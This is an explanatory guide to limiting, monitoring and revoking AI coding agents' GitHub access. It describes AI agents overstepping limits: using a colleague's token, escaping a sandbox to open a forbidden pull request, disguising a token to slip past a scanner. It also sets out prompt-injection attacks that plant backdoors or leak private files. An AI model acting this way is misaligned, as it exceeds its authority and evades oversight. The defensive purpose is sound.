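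SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights focuses more on the workflow's excessive permissions. The permissions seem more important, because GitHub requires the workflow's author to supply a personal access token before an agent can read other repositories. Without one, the agent could not have read the private README it posted.

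Noma used its own repositories, so the test doesn't show how many organisations have a workflow like this. This workflow wouldn't start until someone assigned the issue, although Noma said that an attacker only had to open one and wait.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma suggested GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added one at the time. The trust filter might stop some attacks of this kind, since it covers what the agent fetches through GitHub's MCP server and command-line tool. A maintainer still has to check what text the workflow copies into the prompt.

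### Harmful changes in a patch

An agent that can't push can still return a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. If a developer applies and merges a harmful patch, the harmful code enters the repository through the developer's write access.

*Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how an attacker could do this with Copilot. The company's researchers wrote an issue for an open-source project, and the issue led Copilot to add a back door to its proposed change. They designed the attack to be hard to notice, but it required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot.

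In the login form example, the patch might fix the reported bug and also make the form accept one extra password. The developer would see the form working again and the tests passing. To find the back door, they would have to read the whole patch and ask why each change was necessary.

### Letting a separate job make the changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows try to catch harmful changes before they reach the repository by splitting the work between several jobs. If a maintainer used this system for the login form, it would work as follows:

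1. The agent edits its own copy of the code with read-only access to GitHub. It records its requested actions, such as opening a pull request, in a structured file, and the system saves its code changes as a patch.
2. A detection job without write access examines the request and the patch for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection.
3. If the detection job finds no problem, another job with write access applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request.

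A hijacked agent can request a release or a merge, but the writing job carries out only the kinds of action the maintainer allowed. GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository.

The writing job also limits the pull request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, an agent can by default open one pull request per run, with at most 100 changed files and a patch of at most 1 MB. The pull request starts as a draft, and the agent can't change that. Opening it doesn't start the project's automated tests, which gives a reviewer time to notice a test script that steals secrets.

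The writing job rejects patches that change package lists, instruction files such as AGENTS.md, or anything in a top-level folder whose name starts with a dot, such as `.github`. This would stop an agent from planting instructions for later sessions. It would also block a legitimate fix that needs a new package, so a maintainer may have to relax the rule or add the package by hand.

The file rules wouldn't stop the extra password, because the login code is in an ordinary source file that the agent is supposed to edit. The detection job might catch it, but according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, that job is by default another AI check that uses the same AI engine as the workflow. If the agent's output repeats the wording an attacker used to manipulate it, that wording may manipulate the check too.

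Maintainers can choose a different engine, add conventional security scanners, or turn detection off, for example because it keeps rejecting harmless changes. If the detection job crashes, the system blocks the changes, so an attacker can't get a patch through by crashing it.

GitLost shows a weakness in this separation of jobs. The agent asked to post a comment, which the workflow allowed, and the comment contained a private README. GitHub's filters can remove recognisable secrets and unapproved web addresses, but ordinary text from a private file may contain neither. The detection job checks the saved request and patch, not the live repositories, so it may miss that the text was private. GitHub acknowledges that splitting the work into stages doesn't protect against a token with excessive permissions.

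A maintainer might also unknowingly give the agent a way to publish. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, if a workflow doesn't list any allowed actions, the agent can request one new issue per run unless the maintainer sets `create-issue` to false. In a public repository, anyone can read that issue. The system may also open an issue if it fails to create a pull request, unless the maintainer turns off that fallback.

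Besides issues and pull requests, maintainers can allow actions such as starting other workflows, approving workflow runs that are waiting for permission and, as an experimental feature, merging pull requests that pass certain checks. If a maintainer allows merging and those checks don't require a person's approval, a harmful patch could reach the main branch without anyone reading it, even though the agent has only read access.

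## Can an agent misuse its access with no attacker present?

A coding agent can delete a branch or publish private work even if no one has tricked it. Suppose a developer asks the agent to clean up the old login branches, meaning two abandoned experiments, and the agent also deletes a branch that a colleague still needs. GitHub accepts the deletion if the agent's credential allows it.

### Mistakes, misunderstandings and overreach

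A mistaken command does something the agent didn't intend, as when a pattern meant to delete only `login-old` also matches `login-older-browsers`. When the agent misunderstands an instruction, the command does what the agent intended but not what the developer wanted. In overreach, the agent has information showing that an action is off limits and takes it anyway to finish the task. This counts as "knowingly" exceeding a permission even if the agent has no wish to do harm.

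Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the causes slightly differently. In "honest mistakes", the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as by assuming a shared branch is its own. In "overeager" behaviour, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic separates both from prompt injection and from a model pursuing its own goal, which it says it doesn't currently see in practice.

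Real cases don't always fit one category. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic counts this as overeager behaviour, although it started as a misunderstanding.

### Another person's GitHub token

The clearest case of a misused credential comes from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. During internal testing, someone asked the model to open a pull request, but it wasn't logged in to GitHub. Instead of asking the user to log in, the model searched for a credential, found a personal access token that somebody had left on an internal system, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

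The agent had permission to do the task and access to the system where the token was stored, but it did not have permission to act as the token's owner. GitHub would normally have recorded the owner as the author of the pull request. A machine with no stray credentials would have contained the problem. A cloud session's fresh VM helps, unless somebody has left a token in a shared environment or a saved machine image.

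The system card and Anthropic's two posts about auto mode, the second of which is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describe other cases:

| What the agent did | Authority it had | Limit that would have contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Posted in a public Slack channel from its user's account, with a token it had found | Broad permissions on the user's computer | A machine without the Slack token |
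| Destroyed a user's existing changes in a Git repository | Write access to the files the user was working on | A separate clone for the agent |
| Deleted remote branches | Permission to delete them | A rule against deleting branches |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | Access to the token itself | A credential proxy |
| Tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Access to the report and a way to reach the site | A network rule blocking the site; in this case, auto mode stopped the attempt |

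Anthropic says these incidents came from its own staff's use of the models. They resemble work in cloud sessions more than work by pipeline agents, but Anthropic doesn't say that any happened in a cloud session. Cloud sessions already have some of the limits in the table, such as a separate clone and the proxy's block on branch deletions.

### A pull request that OpenAI didn't want

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published its work on GitHub against instructions. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for long periods and was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

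The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened the pull request.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Nobody suffered an obvious loss, but if the model had posted private source code, closing the pull request would also have come too late to keep it private.

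This case resembles a prompt injection because the agent followed text from a project instead of the developer's instruction. But the text was an ordinary request to contributors, and nobody had written it to manipulate an agent. There would have been no good reason for a filter that looks for hostile instructions to flag it.

The model had permission to run the experiment and post to Slack. OpenAI doesn't say which GitHub credential the model used. If it had held no credential that could open a public pull request, it would have needed to find someone else's token to open one, even after escaping the sandbox.

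It is less clear why the model ignored the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the model may have forgotten this one. That wouldn't explain why it worked around the sandbox, which OpenAI designed to stop outside access.

There is less doubt in another OpenAI case. While trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to get them from the system that graded the submissions. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token to get past the scanner, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. A token without access to other participants' submissions would have kept the model from reading them, whether or not the scanner worked.

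OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. It added a monitor that examines the whole session and can stop it, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity, including one in which the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines.

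### How often agents overreach

These incidents show that overreach can happen, but not how often it does. Anthropic collected hundreds of observations from staff who tested Opus 4.6 and used another model to monitor about 10% of the actions in Claude Code. It reports "occasional" cases of aggressive token use without giving the number of cases or sessions. OpenAI doesn't give rates either.

Newer models have measured rates from a more artificial test. Anthropic put them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Help Net Security reports how often each one used credentials or files placed outside it:

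| Model | Scenarios in which it used them |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's rate is less than a tenth of Mythos 5's, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56 scenarios. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, so the test measures what a model does when it can't finish a task within its limits. An ordinary request, such as fixing a login form, can usually be finished within those limits, which suggests a lower rate in normal use. On the other hand, Mythos 5.2 may have been more careful because it suspected it was being tested.

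Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its boundaries. Anthropic had widened its tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. A model could improve on these tests without improving elsewhere, although OpenAI reports that better results on its own incident-based tests did lead to safer behaviour in use.

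Opus 4.6 shows that a model can behave well on average and still misuse its access. Anthropic tested it in over a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which tempted the model to overwrite a teammate's work or discard uncommitted changes. It was more careful than Opus 4.5, and extra instructions to check with the user made it noticeably safer. Yet it was also the model that used a colleague's token. When it worked through a graphical interface, instructions not to overreach didn't stop it from doing so. Asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and then an issue to tag.

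An outside test of Opus 4.6 produced a much higher rate, but it was much narrower in scope. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the security company Aikido ran the model in OpenClaw on one made-up application, and it exploited a flaw in the application's permission checks in 9 of 10 runs. The model's reasoning was turned off, and the researchers thought that turning it on would probably lead to more refusals. The application's server lacked a check that would have rejected the request whatever the agent tried.

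Monitoring of real use gives far lower rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (individual model responses). But a long coding session contains many completions. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include at least one. The monitor may also have missed some attempts.

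Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own models. The companies have the records, but also an interest in the result, and even a careful search can miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems without authorisation. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

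### Can a reviewer catch overreach?

Requiring a person to approve each command may not stop an agent from using the wrong token, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. It also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

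Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Willison points out that it would have let the other 11% through. Cloud sessions don't let users approve each action, so how many dangerous actions the classifier misses matters more there than how it compares with human reviewers.

That number depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

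besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with a much worse result. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks in which something it was allowed to change sat next to something it wasn't. Of the 253 actions they examined, 142 went too far, and auto mode missed 115 of those, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions. Part of the explanation is that auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. For example, it lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. But the classifier still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions in the group it was supposed to review.

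The deliberately ambiguous tasks probably explain much of the difference. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A developer who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to a force push, which can replace a branch's history.

The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and command output so that hostile text can't reach it. Without the output, the classifier may lack evidence of who owns something, such as a result showing that a token belongs to a colleague.

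Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This doesn't prove that auto mode reduced harm, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for Claude Code sessions in general.

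### Why narrow permissions help whatever the cause

No injection attack was involved when Opus 4.6 used someone else's token, so an injection filter would have had nothing to detect. Making an agent more resistant to injection therefore wouldn't necessarily make it less likely to delete the wrong branch.

A permission limits what an agent can do, whatever the cause. If GitHub rejects deletions of a shared branch, the branch survives whether the agent tries to delete it because of a badly written pattern, a misunderstood request or a stranger's malicious issue. The administrator doesn't have to predict which of these will happen. Anthropic makes the same argument for blocking dangerous actions, although its classifier has to judge each action, while GitHub applies its rule the same way every time.

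Narrow permissions can also lead an agent to overreach. Opus 4.6 searched for a token because it had no GitHub access of its own. If a team gives an agent a token for one repository but leaves an administrator's token on the same machine, the agent may try the administrator's token when its own fails.

The agent also mustn't be able to widen its own access. In one incident that auto mode stopped at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An agent that can grant such a role has an administrator's power, even if its task requires only read access.

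An agent can still make mistakes within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to push to the `fix-login` branch can overwrite a colleague's commits there with a force push, unless a rule blocks it. Limiting the agent's token to that branch's repository wouldn't prevent this, and the colleague would need another copy of the commits to restore them.

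## How should access be granted, watched and withdrawn?

A team can limit a remote agent's access most easily before the first session. After that, someone has to notice a problem and trace everything the agent's credential touched. The steps below are listed in the order a team would take them, because an early choice can make later steps unnecessary. For example, an agent that can't write to GitHub needs no branch rules.

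| Step | Choice | Cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the task needs GitHub | Paste or upload the code if that is enough | Someone applies the result by hand | The agent must fail to push a branch |
| 2. Choose the repository and identity | One repository, through a GitHub App | An owner may have to approve the app | The agent must fail to read another private repository |
| 3. Choose the credential | The shortest-lived one that suits the task | Long tasks need renewals | GitHub must reject the token after it expires |
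| 4. Set branch rules | Require a pull request and a colleague's approval for the main branch | Changes wait for a reviewer | A push to the main branch must fail |
| 5. Separate build secrets | Keep deployment secrets in a GitHub environment that requires approval | Someone approves each deployment | A job on the agent's branch must wait before it can read a dummy secret |
| 6. Set network access | Allow only the sites the task needs | Some installations fail until someone adds a site | A request to an unlisted site must fail |
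| 7. Decide whose text may start or reach the agent | People with write access start it, and one of them reads outsiders' text first | Outsiders wait longer for a response | An outsider's comment must not start the agent |
| 8. Test the limits | Run every check from inside a session | Someone repeats the tests after each change | A push to a permitted branch must succeed |

Many tasks don't need GitHub access. For example, an agent can explain an error message if the developer pastes the message and the code that caused it into the conversation. A larger task may need an uploaded copy of the project. The developer should disconnect GitHub before uploading it, because the session may otherwise still be able to push.

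A GitHub App user token suits a session that one developer starts, and a pipeline agent can usually use the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN. A company that hosts its own sessions can create an installation token limited to one repository at the start of each session.

A new Claude Code environment can reach every site on Anthropic's long default allowlist until somebody clears the "Allow package managers" checkbox. After that, it can reach only the sites the team enters.

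### When to withhold write access

An agent should get no write access to a repository if any of these apply:

- The task ends in an answer, such as a code review or an explanation.
- The team can't protect the main branch, as with a private repository on a free plan.
- Every push starts a build that holds production secrets.
- The agent acts on strangers' text that nobody has read.
- Nobody has time to read the agent's changes.

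The agent can return a patch or a proposed action instead of making the change itself. A person or a separate job can then check it and carry it out.

### Running the checks

The tester needs to try both an action the agent should be blocked from doing and one it should be able to do, because a push can also fail when the connection is broken. In the login form example, the agent should fail to push to the main branch and then succeed in pushing to `fix-login`.

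Testing whether the agent can push to the main branch may start a deployment if the rule that should block the push is missing. A team can try the test first in a spare repository with the same rules. In the real repository, the tester can change one line of the README and add `[skip ci]` to the commit message, which makes GitHub skip workflows. The push has to come from the agent's session, because a push from a colleague's laptop shows only what the rules allow that colleague to do.

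A blocked action tests only the service that blocked it. If a Claude Code cloud session requests a repository that isn't attached, Anthropic's proxy returns a 403 error containing "is not enabled for this session". This shows that the proxy works, but GitHub might still have accepted the token. The team can check which repositories GitHub lets the app access by reading the list in the app's installation settings. The proxy also rejects all tag pushes, so a failed one doesn't test GitHub's own tag rules.

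To check whether the agent can reach build secrets, an administrator can add a made-up password to the production environment on GitHub. The agent then pushes a script that prints "yes" if it can read the password and "no" if it can't. An ordinary test job should print "no", and a job that uses the production environment should wait for approval.

To test how the agent handles text from outsiders, the tester needs a second GitHub account without write access. From that account, the tester posts a comment on an issue, mentioning the agent and asking it to include the word "marmalade" in its reply. The comment shouldn't start the agent. If a maintainer later assigns the issue to the agent and the reply doesn't include "marmalade", the comment may still have reached the model, which might not have followed the instruction. The session's transcript is better evidence of what text the model received.

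Teams need to repeat these tests when they change a token or a rule, or when the vendor changes its product. For example, Anthropic's current proxy no longer has its old branch limit, so a team that tested that limit successfully can't rely on the result now.

### A private repository edited only by employees

Suppose a company on GitHub Enterprise Cloud wants Claude Code cloud sessions to fix bugs in its login service. The agent has to run tests and return a branch, so it needs write access. An owner installs the Claude GitHub App only on the login service's repository and leaves Quick setup off. Developers connect through the browser, and nobody puts a GitHub token in the Claude Code environment's settings.

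The company requires one approval for changes to the main branch, and new commits cancel earlier approvals. One approval is enough if the agent opens pull requests under the developer's name, but the company needs two if they appear under a bot's name. The team can check the name on the first pull request.

The company also requires a code owner to approve changes to workflow and instruction files.

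The production database password goes into a GitHub environment that requires approval. Ordinary tests use a separate database with made-up customer data, which somebody has to maintain. The network allowlist contains only the company's package registry, and the developers turn off connectors they don't need.

Only employees can open issues, but outsiders' text can still reach the agent, for example if a support worker pastes a customer's email into an issue. The company could ask staff to rewrite customer reports in their own words, although this takes time and may lose a detail the developer needs.

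Before using the agent regularly, a developer starts a session and checks that the agent can't push to the main branch, open the payroll repository or reach a site that isn't on the allowed list. The reviewer still has to read each change in full, including the test scripts.

### A public project that accepts outside contributions

Suppose a volunteer project that publishes an npm package wants help sorting issues and fixing bugs. It should use a separate agent for each job, so that the agent that reads every stranger's issue cannot also change code.

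A pipeline agent reads the text of each issue and suggests a label, but it has no tools and no write access. A separate job applies the label using the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN, and only if the label is on a fixed list. A stranger can still get an issue mislabelled. The workflow also needs an API key for the model, so the maintainers set a spending limit on it.

For bug fixes, a maintainer reads the issue and starts a cloud session from the main branch, describing the bug in their own words. They leave out the link to the issue because the agent could follow it and read text written by a stranger. This takes more effort than assigning the issue directly to the agent. If the maintainer wants help with an outsider's pull request, they first check its instruction files, test scripts and dependencies.

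The source code is already public, so the project is most concerned with protecting the main branch and the ability to publish the package. It therefore requires a code owner's approval for changes to workflow files. Its release workflow uses no cache or permanent npm token, and the maintainers turn on npm's staged publishing.

A project with only one maintainer can't require approvals, because nobody else could approve the maintainer's own changes. In that case, the agent should get no write access. It can push to a fork or return a patch, and the maintainer can review the work before merging it.

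The maintainers test this from an account without write access. They open an issue that asks for an invented label and check that the second job rejects it. They also check that a comment from that account can't start the coding agent.

### What GitHub records

An organisation's audit log is a searchable list of actions that only the organisation's owners can open. It covers the last 180 days, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. Each entry shows details such as who acted, what they did and when. For actions outside the website, it also shows how they logged in.

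GitHub's *Investigation areas* names the events to search for after an attack. Some of them are available only if the organisation prepared in advance.

| Question | Event to search for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who copied the code? | `git.clone` and `git.fetch` | GitHub keeps Git events for seven days |
| Who added another way in? | `public_key.create`, `integration_installation.create` and `hook.create` | 180 days |
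| Who removed a ruleset? | `repository_ruleset.destroy` | 180 days |
| Did someone make a repository public? | `repo.access` | 180 days |
| What did a token request through the API? | API request events | Off by default |

The Git events also leave out changes made through the website or the API. If a hijacked agent merges a pull request through the API, for example, the resulting push to the main branch doesn't appear. The repository's activity view, which shows a timeline of pushes, is a better place to look.

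Comments are harder to trace. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists events for editing, pinning and deleting an issue comment, but none for posting one. The leak about the penguin named Otto would therefore leave no comment event in the log. It also lists an event for cache deletions made through the REST API, but the attacker in Khan's attack instead fills the cache until GitHub removes old entries.

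Enterprises can fill some of these gaps by streaming the log to their own storage. GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) describes an option to include API requests, which would cover a comment posted through the API. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, a company can keep streamed events as long as it needs, but the stream excludes activity from before the company turned it on.

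A team therefore needs to start streaming before it connects an agent. In the Cline incident, two weeks passed between the last suspicious nightly run and the unauthorised release. Without streaming, GitHub would already have deleted any Git events from the time of that run. A smaller project can use webhooks to record new comments and pushes on its own server.

### Telling the agent from the developer

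Copilot's work is the easiest to identify. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its commits and the developer who requested the work as co-author. Filtering the audit log by `actor:Copilot` shows its actions. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes additional fields that show enterprise owners whether the actor was an agent and who initiated the event. If the action came from an agent session, the entry also identifies the session.

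Searching the audit log for the agent marker alone may miss some agent actions. For example, GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the marker for deleting an issue comment but not for turning off an IP allow list, which restricts the network addresses that can connect.

If another company's agent acts with a developer's token, investigators have to trace the token. GitHub records the token's hash, a fixed-length fingerprint, with actions taken outside its website. GitHub's *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token* explains how to search the audit log for every event with the same hash. An investigator who doesn't have the token can copy the hash from a suspicious entry.

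Tracing activity by token hash works well only if the agent has its own token. If a developer has shared their `gh` token, commands from the laptop, the agent and a thief all have the same hash. The network address may help to separate them, but only if the organisation had already set the log to include it.

An investigator can follow the session link in Claude Code's commits and compare the transcript with the pushes on GitHub. If a push doesn't match any command in the transcript, a package on the VM may have made it, or someone may be using the token elsewhere. The link doesn't prove that Claude made a commit, because anyone can copy it into a commit message.

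The audit log may not show what led an agent to act. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* notes that the log leaves out prompts sent to Copilot on a developer's machine. Since July 2026, companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts have been able to collect Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). These records can help investigators find a malicious instruction, but they can also contain private code and secrets, so companies have to restrict who can read them.

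### Responding to a suspected leak

If a developer sees a strange comment from their agent, deleting the session won't disable a token that somebody has copied, undo a push or stop a build already running on GitHub. It may also remove the transcript, which could be the best record of what happened.

GitHub's *Responding to a security incident* advises teams to treat a warning as real if they can't quickly rule it out. For a remote agent, the response can follow this order:

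1. Save the transcript and stop the agent's sessions and workflow runs.
2. Revoke the credential.
3. Replace the secrets that the session or its builds could reach.
4. Inspect the repository and remove anything the attacker left behind.
5. Notify the people affected.

If the attacker is still active and saving the evidence would take more than a moment, the team should revoke the credential first.

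Archiving a Claude Code environment doesn't stop its sessions, and they can still use its network secrets until somebody deletes them. Removing a token from the environment's settings doesn't remove it from a running session. Turning off network access leaves GitHub reachable, so a team that wants to cut off a session also has to revoke the GitHub credential.

To stop a pipeline agent, a maintainer can cancel the current runs and disable GitHub Actions for the repository. If Actions stayed enabled, the attacker could start the agent again by opening another issue. Each job's GITHUB_TOKEN expires when the job ends.

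### Revoking the right credential

A developer can withdraw their approval of an app in GitHub's settings, which revokes all the tokens the app holds for them. Anyone on the team who has the token itself can also submit it to GitHub for revocation without logging in. GitHub (2026) extended this service to OAuth tokens and GitHub App user tokens in March, and emails the owner when it revokes one. GitHub can't restore a revoked token, so any other programs that use it will also need a new one.

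The service doesn't accept installation tokens, so an organisation owner may have to suspend or uninstall the app.

If nobody knows which of a developer's credentials leaked, an enterprise owner can delete or block all of them. GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026) describes this option and another that lets members revoke all their own credentials at once. But if employees use personal GitHub accounts, the owner can only block the credentials from accessing organisations that use SSO, and the developer still has to delete them to protect other repositories.

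For a wider attack, GitHub's *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) describes a temporary SSO block for everyone except enterprise owners. An owner can also revoke credentials across the enterprise, but GitHub warns that this is likely to break automations, so recovery could take months. Neither measure affects installation tokens, deploy keys or GITHUB_TOKEN.

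Whoever revokes a token should then try the old value from a trusted machine to confirm that GitHub rejects it. A similar check on npm would have caught the token that Cline missed. An organisation owner who revokes a fine-grained token should also ask the developer to delete it, because the owner's revocation removes the token's access to the organisation but doesn't delete the token.

### Replacing secrets and cleaning up

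GitHub recommends replacing any secret that might have leaked, even without proof that it did. For a cloud session, this includes passwords in the environment variables, the repository and its old commits, as well as the secrets of every workflow that ran the agent's code. An attacker may also have used the environment's network secrets, and the other services' logs may show which data the attacker requested.

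The team should disable the old secrets immediately but keep GitHub Actions off until someone has inspected the workflows and caches. If a harmful script is still in place when builds restart, it can steal the new secrets too.

| What to inspect | Sign of a problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | A push that nobody can explain | Save a copy as evidence, then delete the branch or undo the change |
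| Workflows and test scripts | A new command that reads or sends secrets | Restore the last reviewed version on every branch |
| Releases and tags | A moved tag or a replaced download | Withdraw the release and publish a clean version |
| Caches | Entries saved during or after the attack | Delete them and let clean builds recreate them |
| Instruction files | New guidance, subagents or hooks | Remove them from every branch |
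| Repository settings | An unfamiliar app, webhook, deploy key or runner | Remove it and find out who added it |

If the attack came through a package in the setup script, the team should also replace Anthropic's saved disk image. They should first remove the package from the script, which makes Anthropic run setup again and build a new image. Changing only the allowed sites would also trigger a rebuild, but the new setup would reinstall the package.

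GitHub recommends keeping security staff and engineering managers informed throughout the cleanup, and involving legal and privacy staff if sensitive data is at risk. The law may require the company to report a breach.

Users of a harmful release need to know which versions were affected, when they were available and how to remove anything the release installed, such as OpenClaw in Cline's case.
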